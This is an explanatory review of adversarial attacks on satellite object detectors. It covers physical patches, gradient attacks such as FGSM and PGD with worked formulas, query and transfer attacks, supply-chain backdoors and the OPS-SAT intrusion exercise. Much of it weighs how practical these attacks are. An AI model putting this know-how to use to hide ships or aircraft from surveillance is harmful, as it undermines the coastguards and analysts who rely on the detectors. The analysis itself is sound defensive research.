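# Adversarial attacks on satellite object detectors: what has been shown and which deployment conditions have been left out

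## How a satellite image becomes a detection, and where an attack can enter

A satellite object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that finds ships, aircraft, vehicles and similar objects in satellite images. It returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. Satellites take far more images than people can look through, so coastguards and fisheries officers use these lists to look for boats whose crews want to stay hidden, and traders use them to follow oil tankers.

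An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change, to the image or to the scene in front of the camera, that makes the network give a wrong output. For example, the detector might miss a ship or label bare tarmac as an aircraft. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, trace the problem to image classifiers, which assign whole photographs to categories, and note that most research has focused on image files. Attacks on satellite detectors are harder to reason about because the light and the data go through many steps between the scene and the final list of detections. Some of those steps can ruin an attacker's pattern, and others give the attacker a way in.

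### From the harbour to the tile

Suppose a satellite photographs a 20-metre patrol boat at a quay. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere, reflects off the deck and travels back up to the satellite. In both directions, the air absorbs some of the light and scatters haze into the picture. A telescope on the satellite focuses the light that arrives, with a little blur, and a sensor measures it in several colour bands, recording one number per pixel per band. The boat's size in the image depends on the ground sampling distance, the distance on the ground between the centres of neighbouring pixels. At 30 cm the boat is about 67 pixels long, and at 70 cm it is about 29.

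An image made directly from those first numbers is poor. For example, Dorise, Bellizzi and colleagues (2026), in *TriCCOT*, tested a ship detector on raw images from the VENµS satellite, which contain stripes, noise, blur, stray light and misaligned colour bands. Correction software repairs the brightness values and calculates where on the Earth each pixel belongs. Operators have traditionally run this software on the ground, after the satellite sends down its data.

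A corrected scene is still too big for the network to process at once. Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, describe the remaining steps for a ship detector designed to run on a satellite. A "tiler" cuts the scene into squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels; their average scene had 290 million pixels and produced 327 tiles. The detector processes the tiles one at a time, a "mosaicer" recombines the results, and a last stage decides which data to send to the ground. The grid cut through 53 of the 1,596 vessels in the test tiles, and the detector had to find those vessels separately in each tile they touched. The team ran the detector on a development board, using images already corrected on the ground, so the study is good evidence about the steps after correction but not about correction or the steps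 before it.

### From the tile to a list of boxes

The detector in that study, YOLOX-S, belongs to the YOLO ("you only look once") family, whose networks propose boxes all over a tile in a single pass. Each box has a position and size, a probability for every class of object, and an objectness score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. The software multiplies objectness by the class probability to get the final confidence. If objectness is 0.8 and the probability of "tugboat" is 0.9, the confidence is 0.72. The software then removes boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, and a routine called non-maximum suppression deletes near-duplicates, keeping the highest-scoring box in each overlapping cluster.

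Because confidence is objectness multiplied by class probability, an attacker can suppress a detection by lowering objectness alone. If the objectness in this example drops from 0.8 to 0.3 and the class probability stays the same, the confidence falls to 0.27. That is below the 0.30 threshold that Goudemant and colleagues chose for deployment, so the detector no longer reports the tugboat.

To evaluate a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes drawn by hand. They measure the fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. If the offset is 4 pixels, they share 60 and cover 140, and the IoU falls to 0.43. A detection is usually accepted if its IoU is at least 0.5, so an error of only 4 pixels here makes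 the detection count as a false alarm and the object as missed. This happens most often with small objects.

Before the team shrank it for the satellite hardware, the ship detector found 1,382 of the 1,649 hand-drawn boxes under that rule, missed 267 and raised 236 false alarms. Its recall, the share of real objects found, was 83.8% (1,382 of 1,649). Its precision, the share of reported boxes that were right, was 85.4% (1,382 of 1,618).

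Both figures move with the threshold, so papers usually report mean average precision (mAP) as well. Suppose that some tiles hold four ships and that the detector returns five boxes:

| Confidence | What the box holds | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | ship | 1/1 |
| 0.90 | ship | 2/2 |
| 0.60 | nothing | 2/3 |
| 0.45 | ship | 3/4 |
| 0.20 | nothing | 3/5 |

The average precision for ships is the mean of four values, which are the precision at each row where a ship turns up (1, 1 and 0.75) and 0 for the ship that is never found. This comes to 0.69. Averaging this figure over all the classes gives mAP, which reflects missed objects, false alarms and, through the IoU rule, badly placed boxes.

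mAP does not depend on the confidence threshold at which a detector reports a ship, so it can miss the effect of an attack. Average precision depends only on the order of the boxes when ranked by confidence. If an attack lowers the third ship's score from 0.45 to 0.25, the order and the average precision of 0.69 stay the same, but a detector with a threshold of 0.30 now reports two ships instead of three. The choice of classes also changes the result considerably. The network of Goudemant and colleagues has an average precision of 86.1% when vessel type is ignored, an mAP of 68.9% over the ten most common types, and an mAP of 50.6% over all types. A drop in mAP means little unless the reader knows which classes the researchers included.

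### Three systems under one name

The literature uses much the same terms for three arrangements that would pose quite different problems for an attacker. In the oldest, the satellite only takes pictures, and the detector runs on corrected images in a data centre on the ground. The operator can buy as much computing power as it wants, and an analyst who doubts a result can open the original image.

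An onboard detector runs on the satellite, before any image goes to the ground. It has limited power, usually uses a smaller model, and often processes raw images.

Other detectors run on spacecraft that observe other spacecraft, for docking, repair or inspection. In *Pose Estimation for Non-Cooperative Spacecraft Rendezvous Using Neural Networks*, Sharma and D'Amico (2019) built a network that first draws a box around a target satellite and then estimates its position and orientation from a single grayscale image. They trained and tested it on computer renderings and on photographs of a mock-up. In *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision–Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection*, Welsh, Putane and colleagues (2026) had a model find spacecraft parts that an operator names in ordinary words, so the operator doesn't have to upload new model weights. Researchers have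 also studied adversarial attacks in this field, for example in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023). But there is no atmosphere between the camera and its target, and the target may be only metres away, so results from rendezvous are weak evidence about detecting a ship from 500 km, and vice versa.

Much of the attack research labelled "satellite" or "remote sensing" uses photographs taken from aircraft or drones. Nobody seems to have counted how much, and surveys do not always separate the two kinds of image. Mei and colleagues, for example, treat "satellite or aerial images" as one field. A drone at 100 metres and a satellite can both produce a top-down picture of a car park, and a detector may handle both, but their cameras record a printed pattern very differently.

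### What onboard detectors already decide

On 25 March 2026, Pelican-4, a satellite of the American company Planet, photographed an airport at Alice Springs, Australia, from 500 km up and detected the aircraft in the image using an onboard Nvidia processor. Planet (2026) reported "80% detection accuracy" on raw imagery, based on this one image, and did not separate missed aircraft from false alarms. After a launch on 3 May, the fleet had nine Pelicans, all with Nvidia's Jetson platform for onboard processing, according to The Next Web (2026). Later that month, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (2026) announced in *Onboard AI-Based Object Detector Utilizing a Next-Generation Space-Grade MPU* that its AIRIS unit had detected ships from orbit, and that the company was working on ways to retrain the model on the ground and upload the update.

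*In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of a ship-finding network, run on the small satellite CogniSAT-6. The network performs segmentation, marking the pixels that belong to ships, and software then works out each ship's position, size and heading. The satellite photographs the same port twice, typically two or three days apart, and pairs up vessels of 60 metres or more by position and size. After the first pass it sends every detection to the ground through another satellite. After the second it sends only the ships it could not pair, because the others are assumed not to have moved. The team tried this on three pairs of images in orbit and seven on the ground. Precision and recall exceeded 0.80 for all but one pair of images, but these figures measure how well ships were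 paired across two images, and a pairing of two different ships counts as correct if their size and position agree.

Detections here already determine what the satellite reports to the ground. If someone had hidden a moored ship from the network on the first pass only, the satellite would have reported it on the second pass as a new arrival.

Detections can also determine which parts of an image a satellite sends to the ground. Goudemant and colleagues estimated how much data this could save for 68 scenes of harbours, coasts and canals. Sending small crops around the detected vessels would take 3% of the data and keep 83% of the vessels. Sending every whole tile with at least one detection would take 29% and keep 98%, because a missed vessel is still sent if the detector finds another one in the same tile. An analyst could therefore probably still find a ship hidden from the detector if the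 satellite sent tiles, but not if it sent only crops, because the original image would never reach the ground.

The next step is to use detections to choose where satellites point their cameras. ESA's *AI for marine vessel detection* describes an application on the Φsat-2 satellite that is meant to use the clouds, ocean and ships in an image to determine whether an area needs further monitoring. Ubotica, which developed the software on CogniSAT-6, planned a demonstration with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which a detection by one satellite would trigger others to turn and observe, with a first group of six spacecraft due in summer 2026. Castro Traba and colleagues still listed re-tasking as a future use of their ship-matching system, but on 5 November the trade outlet SatNews ran the headline *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026).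 Once detections steer cameras, an attacker could also use a false ship as a decoy.

General-purpose models have begun to run on satellites too. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) reports that the YAM-9 satellite used Google's Gemma 3, a model that handles both text and images, to classify and describe scenes in response to written requests. By July, it had done this on two live captures. The published accuracy of 88.2% comes from tests on the ground, which measured how well the model sorted scenes into broad categories such as beach or farmland and did not involve locating objects with bounding boxes.

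### Where an attack enters the chain

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or scene that someone has computed to make a model give a wrong output. Fog or an ordinary tarpaulin may also defeat a detector, but neither is computed to do so. In the classic form, the attacker replaces an image x with x + δ, where δ is a pattern spread over the whole picture, and keeps every pixel change below a small limit so that people don't notice it. An adversarial patch has no such limit but is confined to one region, so someone can print it and place it in a scene. The patch need not cover the object. Mei and colleagues compared detectors with patches on the targets and with patches beside them. YOLOv5, the most accurate detector on clean images, ranked third when the patches were on the targets and fell out of the top five when they were beside them.

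A physical attack places a real object or material in the scene, which the camera then records. Mei and colleagues also count interference with the imaging process as a physical attack. A digital attack edits the pixels after the camera has taken the image. A patch that software pastes into a finished image is therefore a digital attack, even if it was designed to be printed. Many results for "patches" are of this kind.

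| Stage | What happens | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Objects reflect sunlight | Physical attack: print, paint or lay out a pattern |
| Air, telescope and sensor | Light travels, blurs and becomes numbers | Physical attack on the imaging, such as a bright light aimed at the camera |
| Correction | Software repairs brightness and position | Digital attack on the stored or transmitted image |
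| Tiling | Software cuts the scene into squares | Digital attack on the scene or on single tiles |
| Detector | The network turns tiles into scored boxes | Study the model, or a copy, to compute the perturbation |
| List of boxes | Software or people act on the result | Falsify the list, which is ordinary hacking and needs no perturbation |

A perturbation has to survive every stage after the one where it enters. A printed sheet on the quay goes through all of them, while a change to the finished product in a ground archive goes through only tiling and the detection network. A change in the archive cannot affect an onboard detector, because that detector runs before the archive receives the file. A digital attack on an onboard detector has to alter pixels on the satellite.

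The remaining terms describe what the attacker knows about the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can calculate how a small change in any pixel would move the objectness score, then adjust the pattern step by step to lower the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to estimate those effects by submitting many images. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the pattern entirely on a substitute model, perhaps a public detector trained on similar images, and hopes it also works on the real one. Any of the three can produce a file or a printed sheet. Mei and colleagues ran their own robustness tests under white-box conditions, which give the attacker the greatest advantage, but noted that real attackers would seldom know that much.

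## What the attacker is assumed to know and reach

A threat model for an attack on a detector is a list of assumptions about the attacker's goal (which mistake they want the detector to make), knowledge (what they know about the network), access (what they can change between the scene and the list of detections) and feedback (whether they learn how the detector responded to each attempt). Many of the assumptions in published attacks are much easier to meet in a laboratory than against a satellite.

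Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the detector. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to hide cars from a detector they knew completely. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to hide vehicles and to make detectors report vehicles that weren't there. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against attackers with two levels of knowledge. In *ColorFD*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) hid aircraft using only the detector's outputs.

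| Study | Goal | Knowledge | What the attacker places in the scene | Feedback during design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Hide cars at one chosen site | Complete, sometimes including the training data | Printed sheets on the roof or around the car | Unlimited, from the real detector |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Hide vehicles or create false ones | Complete for one detector; each patch then also tried on three others | Printed sheets on the vehicle or the ground | Unlimited, from the detector used for the design |
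| Wang and colleagues, transfer | Hide the attacker's own car | An open pre-trained model, nothing about the defence | One printed patch on the roof | Unlimited from the substitute, none from the real detector |
| Wang and colleagues, defence-aware | The same | The final weights and the defence | The same | Unlimited, from the real detector |
| Guo and colleagues | Hide aircraft | None of the network's internals | Four plain coloured squares per aircraft | Repeated queries that return boxes and scores |

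### What counts as success

Researchers define hiding an object differently. Du and colleagues lower the objectness score so that the detector draws no box around a hidden car. Guo and colleagues count an aircraft as hidden if no box labelled "aircraft" overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.3. Under that rule, the attack also succeeds if the detector boxes the aircraft but labels it "ship". But a satellite that sends crops around every detection would still send a picture of the aircraft, and an analyst would probably recognise it.

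A patch that creates false objects can also work against an attacker who wants to hide. When Hartnett and colleagues digitally pasted their patches into images, the detector drew many false boxes inside the patch and, in some images, missed real objects nearby. They point out that putting such a patch on the roof of a vehicle to hide it would be counterproductive, because it would replace one detection with several in the same place.

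None of the four studies aims to flood the detector with false objects, although flooding could overload a satellite's narrow link to the ground. In *Orbit-AWARE*, Geng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) discuss "priority flooding" and the suppression of critical observations in satellites that screen and rank emergency images before sending them, but they consider these as effects of drift, a growing mismatch between the model and its input, rather than of an attack. In the ship-detection study by Goudemant and colleagues, sending every tile with a detection meant transmitting 29% of the data, so one false ship in every tile would more than triple the load. An attacker on the ground would need to place a pattern in each empty tile, so flooding suits an attacker who can edit the images.

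### Knowing the model

Du and colleagues give three reasons for assuming the attacker has complete knowledge of the detector. The detector may come from open-source code, an attacker may obtain a closed detector and reverse-engineer it, and complete knowledge is the worst case for the defender.

The open-source argument applies well to some satellites. Anyone can download the weights of Gemma 3, the model that ran on YAM-9. For a specialised ship detector, though, only the network's design and starting weights may be public. Goudemant and colleagues trained their YOLOX-S network on ship images and then shrank it for the satellite hardware. An attacker who has only the public version is making a transfer attack, even if the architecture is identical.

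Reverse-engineering requires a copy of the model. The copy in orbit is hard to reach, but there are others. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, note that operators have traditionally trained models on the ground and loaded them before launch. An intruder in the developer's computers could therefore obtain the weights without ever contacting the satellite. They think white-box attacks are most likely to come from insiders at the company that builds or owns the spacecraft. (Their terminology differs somewhat from that of Du and colleagues: they list the corruption of training data under white-box attacks, and misleading inputs under black-box and transfer attacks.)

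The worst-case argument is sound, because a detector that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it will probably withstand one who knows less. But a successful attack shows only that the detector has a weakness, which an outsider may have no way to find. Wang and colleagues add that even their defence-aware attacker is weaker than the usual white-box one, who can alter the whole image under test and tailor the change to it. Someone with a printed patch controls one small region and has to prepare the patch before the camera takes the picture.

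### Getting an answer from orbit

The attacker in Guo and colleagues needs no knowledge of the network but has to submit many images to it. The search tests a population of candidate patterns on the detector and improves them over 100 rounds. If each of the four squares takes two numbers for its position and three for its colour, one aircraft has 20 variables. The published population multiplier was 3. If it multiplies the number of variables, as it does in common optimisation software, the search tested 60 candidates per round and made roughly 6,000 queries.

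An attacker with a copy of the detector can easily run this search. If the detector is instead on a satellite that photographs the airfield every two days, testing one candidate per pass would take about 33 years. Even with a different candidate on each of 60 identical aircraft, the search would take 200 days, and someone would have to rearrange the squares after every pass. The search also uses the confidence score of each box, which the operator has no reason to publish.

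In most cases the owner of an object on the ground would not see the detector's output, because an onboard detector reports to its operator. One possible exception is a customer of a service that sells ship detections, who could check whether their own ship was listed. Thummala and colleagues mention another, a diagnostic or maintenance interface that accepts outside queries. A smuggler might guess from a patrol boat's arrival or absence whether they had been detected, but a boat might fail to come for many other reasons.

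A transfer attack avoids this problem because it sends all its queries to a substitute model. Wang and colleagues consider it the most practical option for an attacker, who needs only an open pre-trained model and some images. For simplicity, they assume that the attacker has the same images as the defender, which probably makes the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. Du and colleagues also gave their attacker plenty of data, with 780 training images of one street from a tenth floor and 500 of one car park from a drone, all taken where the patches would later lie.

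An attacker targeting a satellite detector could fill part of this gap with public and purchased images. xView, one of the datasets that Hartnett and colleagues used, contains satellite images at 30 cm per pixel with 60 classes of object. Their method doesn't need hand-drawn boxes for the images it attacks, because it works against the detector's own predictions. Commercial operators also sell pictures of particular sites, so an attacker could buy a picture of their own pattern and run the substitute detector on it. This would show whether the pattern still fools the substitute when photographed from orbit, through the atmosphere, by a camera similar to the target's. It would not show how the real detector responds. The purchased picture may also differ from the real detector's input, because sellers usually correct images on the ground, while an onboard detector may work on raw data.

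An outsider can probably get, at best, a substitute for the target detector, and how well an attack carries over from one model to another is hard to predict. Reviewing earlier work, Du and colleagues report that patterns designed for the detector YOLOv2 worked poorly on its successor, YOLOv3, and on Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. Guo and colleagues found that three detectors were most sensitive to changes in the same parts of an aircraft, the wings and the front and centre of the fuselage, so the best positions for patches may carry over. But they ran a separate search on each detector and did not report trying one detector's patches on another.

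### Ways in

Thummala and colleagues sort the threats to a spacecraft's models by six features of the mission: its purpose, its limits on power and computing, how and when the model learns, how the spacecraft stores it, who can send commands, and how far outsiders can interact with it. The taxonomy is based on reasoning about spacecraft design and on two simulated attacks, so it helps identify possible attacks but gives little evidence of how often they happen.

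The scene is the only entry point that requires no intrusion, since a ship's owner can put anything on the deck. Security checklists have given it little coverage. Thummala and colleagues found that SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, covered training-data poisoning but not changes to an object's appearance that mislead onboard vision. A 2023 guide to satellite cybersecurity from NIST, the US standards agency, did not mention adversarial machine learning.

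Tampering with images in transit is mainly a threat to detectors on the ground. The survey *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) notes that operators increasingly share rented ground stations and pass data through relay satellites from several vendors, which gives an attacker more places to interfere. *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, by Shigol, Peled and colleagues, cites research on planting fake fires in data from MODIS, a NASA Earth-observing instrument, by overpowering its radio signal. When a satellite runs the detector on board and sends down only a list of ships, an interceptor has no pixels to perturb and would have to falsify the list.

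A ground station also sends commands and software up to the satellite. Thummala and colleagues expect rented stations to make intrusions more likely, because remote users get access to the equipment. But they doubt that an intruder who could command the satellite would bother with misleading images, since the intruder could corrupt the model directly or delete it.

The model's supply chain includes its training data, the developers' computers and any bought-in components. Flight-software developers often cannot inspect the code of commercial components, so they may not know how a model inside one was trained. An attacker with access to the supply chain could plant a backdoor during training, which is a hidden rule that makes the model fail when a particular trigger appears and work normally otherwise. The trigger could be a simple marking on a ship's deck. The attacker would then also need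 access to the scene, but would not have to compute a pattern against the finished model. Each retraining and upload, such as those Mitsubishi Heavy Industries plans for its ship detector, gives an attacker another opportunity.

The last entry point is the software on the satellite. In an April 2023 exercise for CYSAT, a space cybersecurity conference in Paris, ESA invited specialists to attack OPS-SAT, a small satellite it operated for experiments. According to Thales (2023), four of the company's researchers used standard access rights to take control of the environment in which onboard applications ran, then introduced malicious code. They could modify images from the satellite's camera and mask chosen areas of the ground while concealing their activity. ESA kept access throughout so that it could restore normal operation.

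This account comes from Thales, which sells security services, and Savage's Janes report, *Thales seizes control of satellite in cyber-security exercise*, also attributes it to the company. Thales describes the set-up as a "test bench" and does not make clear how much of the exercise ran on the satellite in orbit. The team also started with a legitimate user's rights, which an outsider would first have to obtain. Thales does not mention an object detector, but an intruder who can mask part of an image before a detector processes it can hide a ship without computing any perturbation.

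### What the risk scores measure

Shigol and colleagues presented a way to quantify threats of this kind at the SpaceSec workshop in February 2026. They adapted *FRAME* (2025), a general method that combines a profile of the system with success rates from published attacks, and added weights for how easily an attacker can reach the model. The weight is 1.0 for users' equipment, 0.7 for ground systems, 0.4 for the payload (the camera and other instruments) and 0.1 for the bus, which handles functions such as power and steering. They also used weights that rate low orbits as more exposed than high ones, and private operators as more exposed than governments.

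Poisoning and evasion, the category that includes adversarial patches, both appeared in all five applications that Shigol and colleagues scored. The most frequent single attack was an interactive form of poisoning, which appeared in four of the five and averaged 8.42. An interactive form of evasion appeared in two and averaged 7.99. The averages for each combination of application and attack type ranged from 6.36 to 9.35. Shigol and colleagues describe their weights as heuristics, not measured probabilities. When they varied the weights, the scores changed but poisoning still ranked highest.

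The five applications were avoiding radio jamming, two forms of control over a satellite's radio beams, spotting radio interference, and monitoring the satellite's health. The study discusses object detection but does not score it, so neither average applies to a ship detector.

The two averages would be hard to carry over, because in an interactive attack the attacker tries something, observes the result and adjusts. *FRAME* gives an example, with a score of 7.389, in which an attacker controls many infected devices that communicate through a satellite. The attacker varies their traffic, watches which beams the satellite activates, and learns how to make it choose badly. These devices use the satellite's service, so they get constant feedback, while a ship under an onboard detector gets none. The weights also fit poorly, because they describe how hard it is to break into part of the system,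 and light from a patch on a deck enters the camera without any break-in.

### Easier ways to hide

Hartnett and colleagues raise a more basic objection to much of this research, which is that someone who has broken into a defender's network can probably do far more damage than perturbing images would. For physical attacks, they adopt a test from a critique by Gilmer and colleagues, which treats a scenario as contrived if the same attacker could use something easier or more effective. For example, a sticker might defeat a stop-sign detector, but the attacker could also cover the sign with a bag. By this standard, an adversarial patch has to do at least about as well as simple camouflage or decoys, which for a parked vehicle could mean a net, a coat of paint or a dummy.

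The argument about intruders is strong when the intruder controls the whole system, and the OPS-SAT exercise supports it. It is weaker when the intruder needs to stay unnoticed. An operator would question a blacked-out harbour, but an image with a small perturbation looks normal, and a missed ship looks like an ordinary detector error. Thummala and colleagues make the related point that a satellite that can send down little data for checking is a good target for changes that nobody notices immediately.

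Hartnett and colleagues offer one exception of their own. If one service collects images and another processes them, someone who intercepts the images between the two might have a real use for a perturbation, because they control neither the camera nor the detector. This matches a common arrangement on the ground, where one company sells images and another analyses them, but it doesn't fit a satellite that runs its own detector. It might fit future satellites that send images to data centres in orbit, which Thummala and colleagues expected companies to build. Even then, the attack would work only if the receiving service failed to check that the images had arrived unaltered.

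Only a direct comparison could settle whether a physical patch serves an attacker better than a net, and Hartnett and colleagues did not make one. Their printed patches failed in the field, so there was little to compare. A patch has some practical advantages. The roof sheet in Du and colleagues measured 1.19 by 0.84 metres, far smaller than a net that covers a car, and their other design is three strips on the ground that a driver can park among. But a net isn't tied to one detection model, and it can also hide a car from human analysts, who would still see a car with a patch.

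Car tyres on parked Russian bombers are a popular example of a cheap alternative. *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires* (Cotovio and Mezzofiore, CNN, September 2023) describes Maxar satellite images of two Tu-95 bombers with tyres on top at Engels airbase. CNN could not verify the reason, but experts suggested protection against drones, lower visibility or both. *Some Of The Russian Tu-95s Covered With Car Tires Miss Engines* (The Aviationist, 2023) added that some of the aircraft had no engines, which prompted further theories.

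A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that the US military had confirmed the purpose of the tyres. It based this on a public CSIS discussion, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, in which Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". In that passage Moore called this a "classic unclassified example", named no country and gave no measurements. The remark is decent evidence that tyres can confuse some models, but weak evidence about Russia's intentions. The War Zone thought the tyres were probably meant to confuse missiles that compare what is below them with stored images, rather than satellites. People looking at the satellite pictures easily recognised the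 bombers.

Nobody used a model to compute the arrangement of the tyres, so they are not an adversarial perturbation and are easy to replace. Moore worried that if retraining a model to recognise aircraft with tyres takes six months, the other side can put something else on the wings the next day.

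## Attacks that change the image file

An attacker who can edit an image before the detector reads it doesn't need a printed pattern. They can make each pixel a few levels brighter or darker, in a combination chosen to produce a wrong output.

### Which way to move each pixel

Developers train a detector by lowering its loss, a single number that is high when boxes, labels or scores are wrong. They compute the gradient, which lists how much the loss would rise or fall if each of the network's weights changed slightly, and use it to adjust the weights. An attacker with a copy of the model can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient for the image's pixels, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

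The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each component of the gradient is positive, negative or zero, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows.

Suppose a pixel beside a ship has a red value of 120, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and ε is 6. FGSM changes the value to 126 if raising it would increase the loss, and to 114 if raising it would decrease the loss. The size of the change doesn't depend on how steeply the loss rises or falls, because when every pixel has the same limit, the loss rises most if each one moves the full distance in whichever direction increases the loss.

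One such change has almost no effect. If changing one value by one level moves the loss by a millionth on average, changing one red value by six levels raises it by about six millionths. But a tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in three colours has about 3.1 million values, and changing each by six levels in the direction that raises the loss adds about 19.

That sum assumes that the slopes stay the same while the pixels change, and in a real network they don't. Iterated FGSM (I-FGSM) therefore takes smaller steps, of size α, and recomputes the gradient after each one:

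x(t+1) = clip[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t)))]

The clip function keeps each value within ε of the original. With ε at 6, the red value can range from 114 to 126. If α is 1 and the slope is positive for seven steps, the value reaches 126 after six and stays there on the seventh. If the slope is then negative for three steps, because the surrounding pixels have changed too, the value ends at 123. Plain FGSM would have left it at 126. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works in almost the same way but starts from an image with random noise added.

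Papers give ε either in grey levels or as a fraction of the full brightness range. Six levels out of 255 is 2.4% of the range, an ε of 0.02 is about 5 levels, and an ε of 0.1 is about 26. The scale matters for satellites because many of their sensors record more than 256 levels. On a sensor with 4,096 levels, the equivalent of six levels out of 255 is about 96 levels.

### Many boxes instead of one label

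A classifier gives one label for the whole image, so the attacker only has to raise the score of one wrong label above that of the right one. A detector has many more outputs. The ship detector studied by Goudemant and colleagues uses YOLOX-S, which in its standard form proposes 21,504 boxes for a tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and several of them usually overlap the same ship. To hide the ship, the attack has to lower the scores of all the overlapping boxes at once, because if it lowers only the best box's score, non-maximum suppression keeps the next best one.

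The attacker also has to decide which error to cause. Dai and colleagues (2024), in *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, built their loss from separate parts for box position, class and confidence, with adjustable weights. They then added a part that rises as the long side of each box gets longer and the short side gets shorter. They attacked YOLOv4 and three sizes of YOLOv5 with ε at 6 grey levels and ten steps of one level each, using 160 test images from a collection called NWPU VHR-10 and 1,173 from a larger one called DIOR. These are the mAP scores:

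| Detector and images | Clean | FGSM, one step | I-FGSM, ten steps | I-FGSM with box stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4, NWPU VHR-10 | 89.5% | 68.0% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| YOLOv5s, NWPU VHR-10 | 90.4% | 58.3% | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| YOLOv4, DIOR | 71.7% | 43.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| YOLOv5m, DIOR | 73.1% | 46.1% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| YOLOv5l, DIOR | 73.9% | 48.7% | 4.8% | 3.2% |

The one-step attack came from earlier work on ordinary photographs and used its own loss, so the number of steps doesn't explain the whole gap between the one-step and ten-step columns. But Dai and colleagues also varied the number of steps from 1 to 15, and the gains levelled off after about ten.

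The benefit of box stretching is less certain. The experiments covered 64 combinations of weights for I-FGSM on the first detector in the table, then many strengths of the stretching term. Some strengths made the attack weaker than it was without stretching. One combination without stretching brought mAP down to 2.4%, so the fairest comparison is probably 2.4% without stretching against 0.8% with it.

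A detector's mAP can also fall to near zero while it still reports the objects. Suppose the correct box around a ship is 40 by 10 pixels and the attack stretches it to 60 by 6 around the same centre. The two boxes share 240 pixels and cover 520, so their IoU is 0.46. The evaluation counts a missed ship and a false alarm, but the operator still receives a box on top of the ship, so the attack has failed to hide it. The published scores are all average precisions, which don't distinguish stretched boxes from missing ones.

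Stretching boxes can even raise the detector's score when objects are close together, because a stretched box may fit the neighbouring object. In the PGD version of the attack on YOLOv4, adding the stretching term raised the average precision for vehicles from 0.3% to 8.8%.

*Adversarial attacks against object detection in remote sensing images* (2024) proposes another attack with a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. It describes the complexity of these detectors as an obstacle to attackers, but the table suggests that the obstacle is small for an attacker who has the model. Dai and colleagues left transfer to other models for later work.

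### The 2023 benchmark

Mei and colleagues made the first broad comparison of how well models for overhead images resist attack. They ran gradient attacks only on classifiers and tested detectors against patches, so the comparison is not evidence about gradient attacks on detectors, though people sometimes cite it that way.

The classifier tests used 23 networks and AID, a dataset of 10,000 Google Earth images of 30 scene types. When the attacker had access to the model, AutoAttack, a package of several strong attacks, brought even the most resistant networks below 0.05% accuracy. FGSM was much weaker. Most classifiers stayed above 50% accuracy with a small ε, though most fell below 30% with a larger ε.

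Attacks computed on one model and used against another did less damage. FGSM with a small ε was largely ineffective, while I-FGSM with momentum, which blends each new gradient with the earlier ones, transferred best. Perturbations computed on one ResNet also worked on other ResNets, but transfer was poor between convolutional networks, which analyse an image through small neighbourhoods, and transformers, which can relate distant parts of it directly. An attacker whose substitute model belongs to the wrong family may therefore gain very little from it.

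Mei and colleagues trained 20 detectors on DOTA, a collection of 2,806 aerial images containing 188,282 marked objects in 15 classes. They trained the patches on a different collection, with 4,993 aircraft in 446 images. When they added the patches to images with software, YOLOv2 was the easiest detector to fool and Swin Transformer the hardest.

They also printed the patches and photographed them with 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale. The table gives the average confidence for those aircraft with patches designed on YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5 model. The last column is for a pattern that fills the background around the aircraft.

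| Detector under test | No patch | Patch on aircraft | Patch beside aircraft | Background pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.862 | 0.096 | 0.868 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.609 | 0.993 | 0.128 |
| YOLOv5x | 0.909 | 0.852 | 0.901 | 0.198 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.029 |

All of these are transfer attacks, and the background pattern did far better than the others. In the same study, a background pattern designed on YOLOv2 was less effective, leaving YOLOv5x at 0.892 and Swin Transformer at 0.861. Both patterns fill the same kind of area, so most of the difference between them must come from the design. This is evidence that not every busy background confuses a detector.

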